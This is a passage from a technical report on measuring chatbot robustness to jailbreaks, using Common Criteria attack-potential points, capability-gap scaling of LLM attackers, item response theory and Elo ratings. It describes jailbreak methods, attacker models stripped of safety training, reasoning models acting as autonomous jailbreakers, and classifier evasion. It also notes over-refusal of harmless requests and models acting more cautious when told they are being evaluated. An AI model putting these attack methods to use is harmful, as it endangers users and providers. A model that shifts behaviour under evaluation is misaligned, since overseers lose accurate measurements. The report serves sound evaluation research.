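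Suppose a team of jailbreak experts spends six weeks attacking a chatbot with software they wrote themselves. The developer has described the filter to them under a confidentiality agreement and promised not to close their accounts. The table shows the points for each factor and the team's score.

| Factor | Points | Invented red team |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months | 7 |
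| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical information | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialized, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several kinds of custom-made | 4 |
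| Total | | 20 |

The levels of knowledge depend on how closely the developer guards the information. Restricted information goes to outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, and only a few people know critical information. Opportunity covers how long an attacker needs access, how many copies of the product the attack needs, and the risk of detection.

The total places an attack in one of five bands. A developer decides in advance which attackers the product should resist, and the claim fails if any attack within those attackers' range succeeds. The lowest-scoring successful attack therefore limits the resistance the developer can claim. The standard labels its five levels of testing AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

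| Points needed by the easiest successful attack | Band | Strongest claim the product can still make |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | resists Basic attackers (AVA_VAN.1 and 2) |
| 14–19 | Moderate | resists Enhanced-Basic attackers (AVA_VAN.3) |
| 20–24 | High | resists Moderate attackers (AVA_VAN.4) |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | resists High attackers (AVA_VAN.5) |

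Evaluators score an attack by the resources it required. If the team's only successful jailbreak needed everything the team had, it scores 20, and the developer can still claim resistance to Moderate attackers. If one of the experts found the jailbreak in the second week by typing into the chat window, without using the filter's description or the software, it scores 2 + 6 = 8, and the developer can't claim resistance to attackers at any level.

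The methodology gives the example of a login code of at least four digits. The system's restrictions leave 5,026 possible four-digit codes, and a lockout limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so guessing the code takes about 42 hours on average. A layman with no special knowledge or equipment could do that, so the attack gets 1 point, which is far too few to support any claim.

A higher claim also requires a more thorough search. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators only look for known weaknesses in public sources. From AVA_VAN.3 they also read conference papers and university theses, and at the two highest levels they follow a preset plan to examine the design documents. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from Sweden's certification body, states that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation assures resistance only to Basic attackers and does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential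 or more. AI developers seldom state such a limit when they report a robustness figure.

### Where the points fit AI models badly

A failed attack campaign does not show that a system resists every attacker in the same band. The invented team had 20 points, but so does an expert (6) who spends two months (7) with sensitive information (7) and standard equipment (0), and that person might try different attacks. Common Criteria acknowledges that the factors can substitute for one another, and that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology.

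The opportunity factor can also change the result by two bands. Without the promise to leave accounts open, an attack that needs six weeks of access and risks detection would get 10 points for opportunity, and the invented team's total would be 30. An attacker who develops the jailbreak on a similar open model and needs the real product for only an afternoon would get 1 point. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the provider notices and blocks attackers, and on whether attackers can practice elsewhere.

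Time, equipment and expertise also work differently when the attacker can use AI. An attacker who runs a hundred agents in parallel can do months of work in days. A subscription to a strong model counts as standard equipment, which scores 0 points, but it may replace an expert, who scores 6. Under the methodology, freely distributed attack tools similarly reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The basic score also excludes unlikely chance events, whereas a jailbreak may work on one try in 200.

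Slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, describe related difficulties in moving from smartcards to connected devices. Remote attacks matter more than physical ones, an attack that spreads to many devices is catastrophic, developers patch the devices regularly, and evaluators have hardly considered attacks made of several parts. All of this applies to chatbots. The smartcard version of the points system scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, which would suit published jailbreaks.

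### How well evaluators imitate experts

A Common Criteria evaluator is supposed to act as an attacker with a given attack potential. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) tested how well researchers imitate attackers who guess passwords. They compared four automated guessing methods with a professional password-recovery firm on passwords collected under several sets of rules.

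On passwords that had to mix four types of character, one popular tool guessed about 2% with its default settings and 30% when an expert configured it. Expert configuration raised another tool's share from under 3% to 29%. Many published studies had used the defaults. The professionals guessed 44% of these passwords and 33% of each of two sets of longer ones, with up to 100 trillion guesses per set. They were often slower than the automated methods at first, but their results improved sharply after an analyst studied the passwords already guessed and wrote new rules.

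No single automated method matched the professionals. The four well-configured methods together came close, at least up to about 10 trillion guesses, when a password counted as guessed if any of them guessed it. The same approach might work for AI red teams, although jailbreaks are less uniform than password guesses. The study also found that the methods mostly agreed on which set of passwords was stronger, but the number of guesses they needed for a single password could differ by more than 12 orders of magnitude. By analogy, a red team's tools may rank two models correctly and still be badly wrong about a particular dangerous request.

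### The capability gap

When the attacker is a language model, evaluators can measure its ability and the target's with the same test. The capability gap is the difference between the two scores. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measures how attack success depends on this gap in more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

The attackers were 22 open models whose safety training had been removed by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. Without this step, many would have refused to attack, and a refusal would have looked like a lack of skill. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate judge scored every reply.

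The researchers used the attack methods PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. PAP tries a variety of persuasion strategies without learning from the replies. Crescendo builds up to the harmful request over a conversation. For each pairing of attacker and target model, the researchers kept the success rate of the most successful method.

They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science questions, perhaps because jailbreaking relies on persuasion. Against most targets, the highest success rate any attacker reached fell slowly as target scores rose toward 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that. A better judge inside the attack helped the attacker pick its best attempt, but made no difference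 when all 25 attempts counted.

Panfilov and colleagues do not simply subtract one score from the other, because a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 probably reflects a larger improvement than one from 0.20 to 0.30. They convert each score *p* with the logit function, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 at 50% and stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the first rise counts as 2.50 and the second as 0.54. For a typical target, they estimate

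gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

A target that scores 0.80 has a logit of 1.39, and an attacker that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.49, so the gap is −0.90. The second line gives 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79, or about −2.34, which converts to a success rate of about 9%. Against the same target, an attacker that scores 0.85 has a logit of 1.73 and a gap of 0.35, which gives a success rate of about 45%. If attacker and target have the same score, the predicted success rate is 31%.

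The pattern also appeared with a second set of requests, about catastrophic harms, with higher success rates. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family of open models predicted the results on leading closed models well. This is good evidence that success depends on the attacker's ability.

### Using the gap to correct a result

The formula is too rough for an evaluator to calculate a stronger attacker's success rate from a weak attacker's measured rate, mainly because targets with the same test score can differ so much in robustness.

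Each target's score is constant, so fitting a curve to one target's results tests only how success rises with the attacker's score. The gap between the two scores predicts success across targets only if they all have roughly the same intercept, the number that is −0.79 in the formula. The published intercepts for 27 targets run from −4.15 to 2.98. If the attacker and target had equal scores, these two intercepts would give success rates of about 2% and 95%.

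The next table takes an attacker that scores 0.62 and compares the general formula with the curve fitted to each target's own results.

| Target | MMLU-Pro score | General formula | Target's own curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.21 | 91% | 12% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 90% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 67% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.59 | 36% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 30% | 94% |

Llama-2-7B is one of four older models, three from the Llama 2 series and one from Llama 3, that were far more robust than their test scores suggested. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training made them so. Llama 2 models also refuse some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model appears to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models were about as robust as their scores suggested. A developer can therefore make a weak model hard to attack, but may not do the same for later models.

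The researchers left these four models out when they calculated the formula. Yet 19 of the 27 intercepts are positive, and the median without those four models is 1.23, which would give 77% at equal scores instead of the formula's 31%. The individual fits appear to use only two of the four attacks, but that should make the intercepts lower, not higher. The formula's prediction of 9% in the example above may therefore be much too low for a typical target.

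The intercepts also tend to be higher for the larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which suggests that the formula overstates how much general ability protects a model. By each model's own curve, the attacker that scores 0.62 succeeds 97% of the time against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% against the largest, although the two models score 0.16 and 0.63. The gap is wider for a weaker attacker. One that scores 0.31 would succeed about 90% of the time against the smallest model and 52% against the largest.

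The closed models may appear robust partly because they were tested less heavily. To save money, the researchers ran TAP on them with only the strongest attackers and did not run PAP or Crescendo, which had done comparatively well against the more robust targets.

An evaluator who starts from a measured success rate avoids the problem with the intercept and needs only the slope, which is 1.73 in the formula. Suppose the attacker that scores 0.62 achieves 5% of its goals. Moving to an attacker that scores 0.85 adds 1.25 to the gap and 1.73 × 1.25, or about 2.15, to the logit of the success rate, raising the estimate to 31%. But the slope also varies by target. The lowest published value, 0.92, gives 14%, and the highest, 2.31, gives 48%. For OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slopes give 14% to 19%, though the curves fit these models less well than most.

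This calculation fails if the weak attacker never succeeds, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. Panfilov and colleagues replace a zero with half a success, which makes the estimate depend mostly on the number of goals tested. Half a success in 50 goals is a rate of 1%, which the same adjustment raises to 8%. With 500 goals, the rate is 0.1% and the adjusted rate is 0.9%.

### General ability as a stand-in for attack skill

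A language model can do well on a general test and still be a poor attacker. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, a single set of instructions and let each converse with nine targets for up to 10 turns. DeepSeek-R1 got a reply with the maximum harm score on 90% of 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%.

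Qwen3 had the knowledge it needed, but it often revealed its persuasion tactics to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds once it noticed that an attack had worked. MMLU-Pro does not measure these tendencies. Evaluators who use an off-the-shelf model as an attacker therefore have to check that it pursues the goal, or they may mistake its reluctance for the target's robustness.

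The software around the attacker matters too. In a control test, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering, and only 4 of the targets' 900 replies reached the maximum harm score. They concluded that their method required reasoning. The open models in the study by Panfilov and colleagues often succeeded without such reasoning, but they had attack programs that tracked replies and fed scores back to them.

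Training a model to attack can also make it better at attacking without raising its general test score. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss this, but they note that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones. Results from 2026 make that less reassuring. Besides the transfer that *Learning to Inject* found, *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that improved by attacking other models during training. It had some success against every model it trained against, and on a set of prompt-injection tasks it beat GPT-5.5, which was instructed to attack but not trained to.

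The formula also omits safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers. These can make a weak model hard to attack, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest known attack on deployed classifiers evades them almost completely.

### Whether human red teams will lose their effect

To forecast how human red-teamers will do against future models, Panfilov and colleagues assign them a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. Their formula then predicts a success rate of 64% against a target that scores 0.80, 31% against a target with the same score as the human, and 11% against a target that scores 0.95. On this view, human red teams will gradually stop finding weaknesses, and a lack of successful attacks will become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

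No people took part in their experiments, so the human score is an assumption. The score measures knowledge of academic subjects, and the best jailbreakers may not be the people who would score highest. People also carry what they learn from one request to the next, and the researchers list their four attacks' failure to do this as a limitation. Human capability is also not fixed if people can use AI tools that improve along with the targets.

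The forecast is also very sensitive to small differences in the target's score near the top of the test. For the same human attacker, the predicted success rate is 4.6% against a target that scores 0.97 and 0.7% against one that scores 0.99. The prediction changes almost sevenfold, even though a few faulty questions could account for much of the two-point difference in scores.

Most evidence so far on human attackers compares them with automated ones. In 2025, participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues together beat every defense they faced, while the automated search did not. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual attempts 47.6%. If participants chose their own approach, some of that difference may reflect who decided to automate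 and which challenges they picked.

GPT-Red is stronger evidence that automated attackers have caught up with human ones. OpenAI took test environments for which human red-teamers had written prompt injections in 2025, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The new attacks had a substantially higher average success rate. *GPT-Red* cautions that this does not make the model better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. People also still add to automated testing, as the expert did in FAR.AI's tests of the two weaker models.

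None of this tests the forecast directly, because an automated attacker can overtake people without people getting any worse. A direct test would have the same red-teamers attack a series of increasingly capable models, with the same goals and the same amount of time for each. Even then, a falling success rate would not show that the models' general ability was the cause, because developers also improve safety training and filters from one model to the next.

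*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) confirmed on several newer models that measured robustness, the share of attacks resisted, falls as the attacker gets stronger. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. When it attacked itself, it succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% with the full query budget.

The second figure is close to the 31% that the formula predicts for an attacker and target of equal ability, but probably by coincidence. The formula comes from jailbreaks with at most 25 tries, and here a larger budget more than doubled the success rate while the capability gap stayed at zero. In the same study, a ready-made database of attack strategies helped the weaker attacker more than the stronger one. An evaluator with only a weak attacker model can therefore make up some of the difference with better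 knowledge of past attacks.

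## Placing attacks and models on one scale with item response theory

A score on a general ability test is an imperfect measure of attack skill, partly because the test contains no attacks. Item response theory instead uses the record of which attacks worked on which models to estimate how hard each attack is to block and how robust each model is. If enough of the attacks were tried on more than one model, evaluators can compare two models even if most of the attacks on them were different.

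### From exam questions to attacks

Item response theory comes from school testing, where a student who scores 90% on an easy exam may know less than one who scores 70% on a hard exam. The theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. To measure robustness, evaluators treat models as the students, attacks as the questions, and a blocked attack as a correct answer. A difficult attack is therefore one that models often fail to block, whether or not it was hard to create.

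In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, a model with ability *θ* blocks an attack of difficulty *b* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

The model blocks the attack half the time if its ability equals the attack's difficulty, 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 95% of the time if it is three units higher. The formula is equivalent to logit(*P*) = *θ* − *b*, which has much the same form as the capability-gap curve but uses fitted values instead of test scores.

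Suppose model A blocks 95% of a set of attacks of difficulty −1, and model B blocks 70% of attacks of difficulty 2. The logit of 0.95 is 2.94, so A's ability is −1 + 2.94, or about 1.94. The logit of 0.70 is 0.85, so B's ability is about 2.85. B is more robust despite its lower percentage. The formula also predicts that if the two sets of attacks were swapped, A would block only about 49% and B would block about 98%.

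The ranking depends on B's attacks being 3 units harder. A's logit is 2.10 higher than B's, so A would be the more robust model if B's attacks were less than 2.10 units harder. For the two systems at the start of this report, which stopped 99% and 80% of attacks, the threshold is 3.21 units.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, for each attack:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

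Discrimination (*a*) describes how sharply an attack separates robust models from weak ones. A model whose ability is one unit above an attack's difficulty blocks it 88% of the time if *a* is 2, but only 62% of the time if *a* is 0.5. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ambiguous quiz question, "What is a capital of Georgia?", whose answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Knowing more geography hardly helps, so the question's discrimination is close to zero. An attack whose success is mostly luck, or whose replies are hard for the judge to score, would also have low discrimination.

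Discrimination can change a ranking. If the easy attacks used on A had a discrimination of 0.5, A's 95% would imply an ability of −1 + 2.94/0.5, or about 4.89, well above B's.

In the Rasch model, two models that block the same number of attacks from the same list get the same ability. In the two-parameter model, each blocked attack counts in proportion to its discrimination. As *Position* (2025) points out, two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different abilities. This weighting makes sense for measuring a trait, but an attack with low discrimination may still do serious harm when it works.

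### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Evaluators usually know neither the abilities nor the difficulties in advance, so they have to estimate both from a table of results. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe one procedure, which they use on knowledge tests:

1. Choose rough starting values from the results.
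2. Hold the questions' difficulties and discriminations fixed, and find the abilities that fit the results best.
3. Hold those abilities fixed, and find the difficulties and discriminations that fit best.
4. Rescale all the values, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

The rescaling is necessary because the results do not determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.94 is meaningful only in comparison with other values on the same scale. Takayama and Shimizu add that the procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best.

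How precisely evaluators can estimate an attack's difficulty depends mainly on how many different models they test it on. Repeating an attack 50 times on one model gives a more precise blocking rate for that model, but it doesn't increase the number of models. School exams can use thousands of students to estimate a question's difficulty, while AI evaluators often have tens or hundreds of models, some of which are closely related and tend to fail in the same way.

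### Why separate tests need shared attacks

Suppose one team tests A, another tests B, and the two teams have no attacks or models in common. Adding 3 to B's ability and to the difficulty of every attack used on it would not change any prediction, so the results cannot show which model is more robust. Estimating the difficulties of −1 and 2 in the example therefore requires some overlap between the tests.

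A third model that faces both sets of attacks can provide this. If it blocks 80% of A's attacks and 17% of B's, the logits are 1.39 and −1.59, so B's attacks are about 3 units harder. Alternatively, both teams can run the same additional attacks. If A blocks 50% of these and B blocks 71%, B's ability is about 0.90 higher. With 50 shared attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.1 to 1.7, so a small overlap gives only a rough comparison.

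In testing, the shared questions are called anchors. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) uses them to compare students who took AI-written exams with students who took exams made from standardized-test questions. Including both groups' answers to a pre-test made it possible to place them on one scale, but this required assuming that each student's ability stayed constant.

That assumption can fail for AI models too, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that one commercially hosted model's scores changed on 33.6% of the questions in a truthfulness test after two months, when ordinary variation would have explained about 2%. Evaluators who use a model as a link therefore need a fixed copy of it. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates models that play games,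 anchors its scale to a group of unchanged models so that adding new ones does not shift it.

Shared attacks can also become outdated. If B's developer trained on a published attack and A's did not, the attack is no longer equally difficult for both models. Sung and colleagues tracked collections of questions that people had written to trick question-answering models. They scored each collection mainly by how much more likely skilled people were than skilled models to answer correctly. The score of the top collection in 2020 fell sharply over the next four years, and two other collections have been easier for models than for people since 2022.

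*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the previous release. But the two releases used different models, requests, attacks and evaluators, so the drop does not show that models became more robust. Running some of the old attacks on both groups of models, with the same evaluator, would link the two sets of results and help separate the effect of better defenses from that of easier tests.

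### A simulation of security products

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) compared item response theory with simple averages on simulated data. One scenario had eight invented security products and six types of attack, with difficulties from −1.5 for port scans to 2.0 for attacks by state hackers. A third of the pairings of product and attack were missing, and some products faced mostly easy attacks while others faced mostly hard ones.

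The average detection rate ranked the third-best product first, because that product had faced easier attacks, and ranked the second-best product, which had faced mostly sophisticated attacks, fifth. Item response theory recovered the correct order.

A much weaker product could benefit in the same way. Kang calculates that a product with ability −0.5 tested at difficulty −1.5 would detect 73% of attacks, the same share as a product with ability 2.0 tested at difficulty 1.0. If the weaker product's attacks were another half unit easier, it would detect 82% and rank above the stronger one.

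Kang repeated the comparison for 150 combinations of missing data and ranges of difficulty. The rank correlation with the true order (1 means the orders are identical) fell as low as 0.24 for simple averages, but never below 0.993 for item response theory. Simple averages did much better when results were missing at random, with a minimum of 0.77. Most of the error therefore came from products facing attacks of different difficulty, which can easily happen when each developer chooses its own red team.

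These are best-case results for item response theory, because Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter formula that the method then fitted. Real attacks may not follow that formula. Kang also required at least two types of attack per product and at least three products per type of attack. This requirement does not guarantee a link between different laboratories' results, since two laboratories could each meet it with entirely separate products and attacks.

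### What real safety benchmarks show

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 questions in total. Five of the benchmarks mainly test whether models refuse harmful requests. The others cover excessive refusal, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. The questions were fixed in advance, so the study did not measure how models resist an adaptive attacker.

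The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark. They rejected the Rasch model because discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. The Rasch model still scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks under a criterion that heavily penalizes extra parameters, a result the researchers attribute to the size of the penalty.

The discrimination estimates were unstable, even with this many models. The researchers repeatedly split the models into two random halves, fitted each half separately, and selected the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An evaluator with ten models would probably get much less reliable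 estimates.

The researchers then used the 134 models with complete scores to check whether one underlying ability could explain the results on all eight benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical tests indicated two factors and others indicated three, but all of them ruled out a single factor.

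Once evaluators know how difficult each question is, they can use much shorter tests. A question gives the most information about a model when the result is hard to predict. In the two-parameter model, the information is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the probability of a correct answer. If two attacks have the same discrimination, one that a model blocks half the time gives about 25 times as much information as one that it blocks 99% of the time.

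*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to choose questions one at a time. After each response, a program updated the model's estimated ability and selected the most informative remaining question. This is called adaptive testing, but it differs from an adaptive attack because the program picks questions from a fixed list rather than writing new ones.

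They tested the method on six benchmarks, using between 29 and 82 models. In each run, they held back ten models and compared their ranking on the short test with their ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows how many questions adaptive testing needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation that the same number of randomly chosen questions produced.

| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions needed | Correlation with random questions |
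|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, but it doesn't always. On SafetyBench, it never reached 0.90, while random selection reached it with about 556 questions. On HarmBench, random selection was just as good. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did find an advantage on HarmBench with about ten questions, but with 50, random selection was at least as accurate at predicting full scores on five of their eight benchmarks. At best, a short test reproduces the full benchmark's ranking, including its faults.

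Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates can separate models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates are less certain because they depend on very few failures. If all 1,000 questions had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the ability estimate would have a standard error of about 0.16 for a model that scored 95.7%, and about 1 for a model that scored 99.9%, with a single failure.

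They warn that the difficulties and discriminations apply to the group of models tested and are not fixed properties of the questions. An evaluator who reuses values from an old study therefore needs to check them on current models.

### Where the method breaks

The biggest problem with applying item response theory to red teaming is that an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the model responds. An attack refined against one model over hundreds of queries may be easy for another model to block, so it has no single difficulty. Successive attempts also depend on one another, whereas item response theory assumes that results are independent once the model's ability and the attack's difficulty are known.

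Evaluators can partly avoid this by treating a whole attack procedure as the question, such as whether a particular search program achieves a particular goal within 800 queries. Every model then faces the same procedure, though not the same text. The estimated difficulty applies only to that query limit. The approach works poorly if an expert adjusts the procedure to each defense, because the difficulty then depends on how much work the expert put in.

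Another problem is that a model may resist some kinds of attack much better than others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but individual success rates ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average, about 9%, and half the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

A single ability could still produce such ranges, since some attacks may be harder to block than others. But a single-ability Rasch model requires the attacks' order of difficulty to be the same for every model, and the worst failures that *Jailbreak Foundry* lists for these two models came from different attacks. A multidimensional version of the method gives each model several abilities, and each attack a separate discrimination for each ability. It also has many more values to estimate, up to about 25,000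 for 134 models in the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted.

A model that refuses everything also gets a high ability estimate. In the same study, models that did well on two of the harmful-request benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). When the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the models' estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units. In the Rasch model, that would raise a blocking rate of 50% to about 84%, even though the models had not changed. Evaluators therefore need to report refusals of harmless requests alongside ability.

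Averaging the two kinds of benchmark does not solve this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the opposing scores partly cancel out, so when most of the benchmarks reward refusal, a model can raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind.

A model can appear robust because it did not understand the attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Possible explanations include that the models recognized the attack, that they could not decode the altered request, or that the evaluator could not read the reply. Only the first is robustness, and the second may not apply to a more capable model.

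Item response theory gives no reliable information about attacks harder than any in the test. If a model blocks every attack, its best-fitting ability is infinite. Software may still print a finite number, but only because it uses a prior assumption that extreme abilities are unlikely. Likewise, if an attack beats every model, its best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed all questions on which the models did not differ, because such questions do not help to rank the models. A red team that did the same could throw out the attack that matters most, so it should separately report any attack that beats every model.

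### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Ratings from games offer another way to build a common scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, each competitor has a strength, and competitor *i* beats competitor *j* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. Chatbot leaderboards often use it to rank models based on a judge's comparisons of their replies to the same prompts. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes that only differences between ratings are meaningful.

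Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve on a different scale, on which one unit is about 174 points. If A and B from the earlier example had Elo ratings, B's would be about 157 points higher. The traditional Elo system updates ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

Here *K* sets the size of the adjustment, and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *am-ELO* (2025) criticizes this system because the ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two players start at 1,000, *K* is 32, and each beats the other once. The player who won first ends at about 998.5 and the other at about 1,001.5. Bradley–Terry ratings avoid this by fitting all the results at once, which is why *SciArena* (2025) uses them for its leaderboard.

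Fitting all the data at once does not protect against duplicates. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) ranked 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model did badly. With 250 copies, that model's Elo rank had already dropped considerably, although no model had changed.

Item response theory is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a system blocks nine of ten equally difficult attacks, so its estimated ability is 2.2 units above their difficulty. If someone adds ten copies of the attack that worked, the system blocks 9 of 20, and its estimated ability drops to 0.2 units below their difficulty. The copies are scored as new evidence, although they only repeat what the first one showed. This could easily happen by accident, because jailbreak collections often contain many variations on one idea.

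Liu and colleagues propose ratings based on a game in which one player picks prompts that separate the models, and two others pick models. The ratings come from an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Copying a prompt gives the first player no new option, so the top model kept its place even with 500 copies. This protection is guaranteed only for exact copies, though the ratings changed gradually when the researchers added near-copies.

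A simpler approach is to give each family of attacks the same total weight, as *Schedule, Rank, Profile* does for games, but this requires deciding which attacks belong together. Duplicate attacks have no effect on a worst-case success rate, because each goal counts only once, however many attacks achieve it.

### Rating attackers and defenses together

Game ratings suit adaptive attackers better than fixed difficulties do, because a rating describes the attacker and not a particular text. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, used them in an online jailbreaking game called Bad Words. It treats each round as a match between a player and a combination of a prompt and a model, and its leaderboard rates players, models and prompts. Rating every combination separately would require a great many rounds. A formula with a separate term for each part needs fewer:

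logit(chance that the player wins) = player's skill − model's resistance − prompt's difficulty

With enough overlap, such a formula can compare two models that faced different players. But skill in a word game may not carry over to getting a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. LMSYS also considers easily persuaded models more controllable, not worse.

In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams built defenses for two language models and attacked each other's defenses. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that the contest ranked attackers by their total points and defenders by their best defense. Such points depend on who enters, so a mediocre attacker would score more in a year with weak defenses. A fitted scale could account for this if some attackers or defenses took part in both of the years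 being compared.

*The Token Games* (2026) provides a template for such a scale from outside safety research. Language models duel by writing puzzles for each other, and the paper estimates each model's ability to write puzzles separately from its ability to solve them. *SoK* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, also assesses attackers and defenders separately, but it uses several measures for each, and for judges, instead of one scale. The measures for attacks include how well they transfer to other models and how much they cost to run.

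Panfilov and colleagues ran many attackers against many targets on the same goals, so their data would suit a joint rating. Fitting a strength for each attacker and a resistance for each target would remove the need for general test scores and quantify the unusual robustness of the older Llama models. The ratings would apply only to attackers with the same number of tries.

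## What it proves when a red team finds nothing

If a model blocks every attack in a test, evaluators cannot use item response theory to rate it reliably. They call such a test a null result. How reassuring a null result is depends mostly on the red team's detection rate, the chance that the team would have found a serious flaw if the system had one.

Suppose an evaluator initially gives a system a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and the red team never reports a flaw that isn't there. Of 200 such systems, 100 would be flawed. A team with a 90% detection rate finds nothing in 10 of the flawed systems and in all 100 sound ones, so a null result leaves a 9% chance of a flaw (10 of 110). A team with a 20% detection rate finds nothing in 80 of the flawed systems and in all 100 sound ones, so a null result leaves a 44% chance (80 of 180), only slightly below the initial 50%.

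This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For a team that raises no false alarms,

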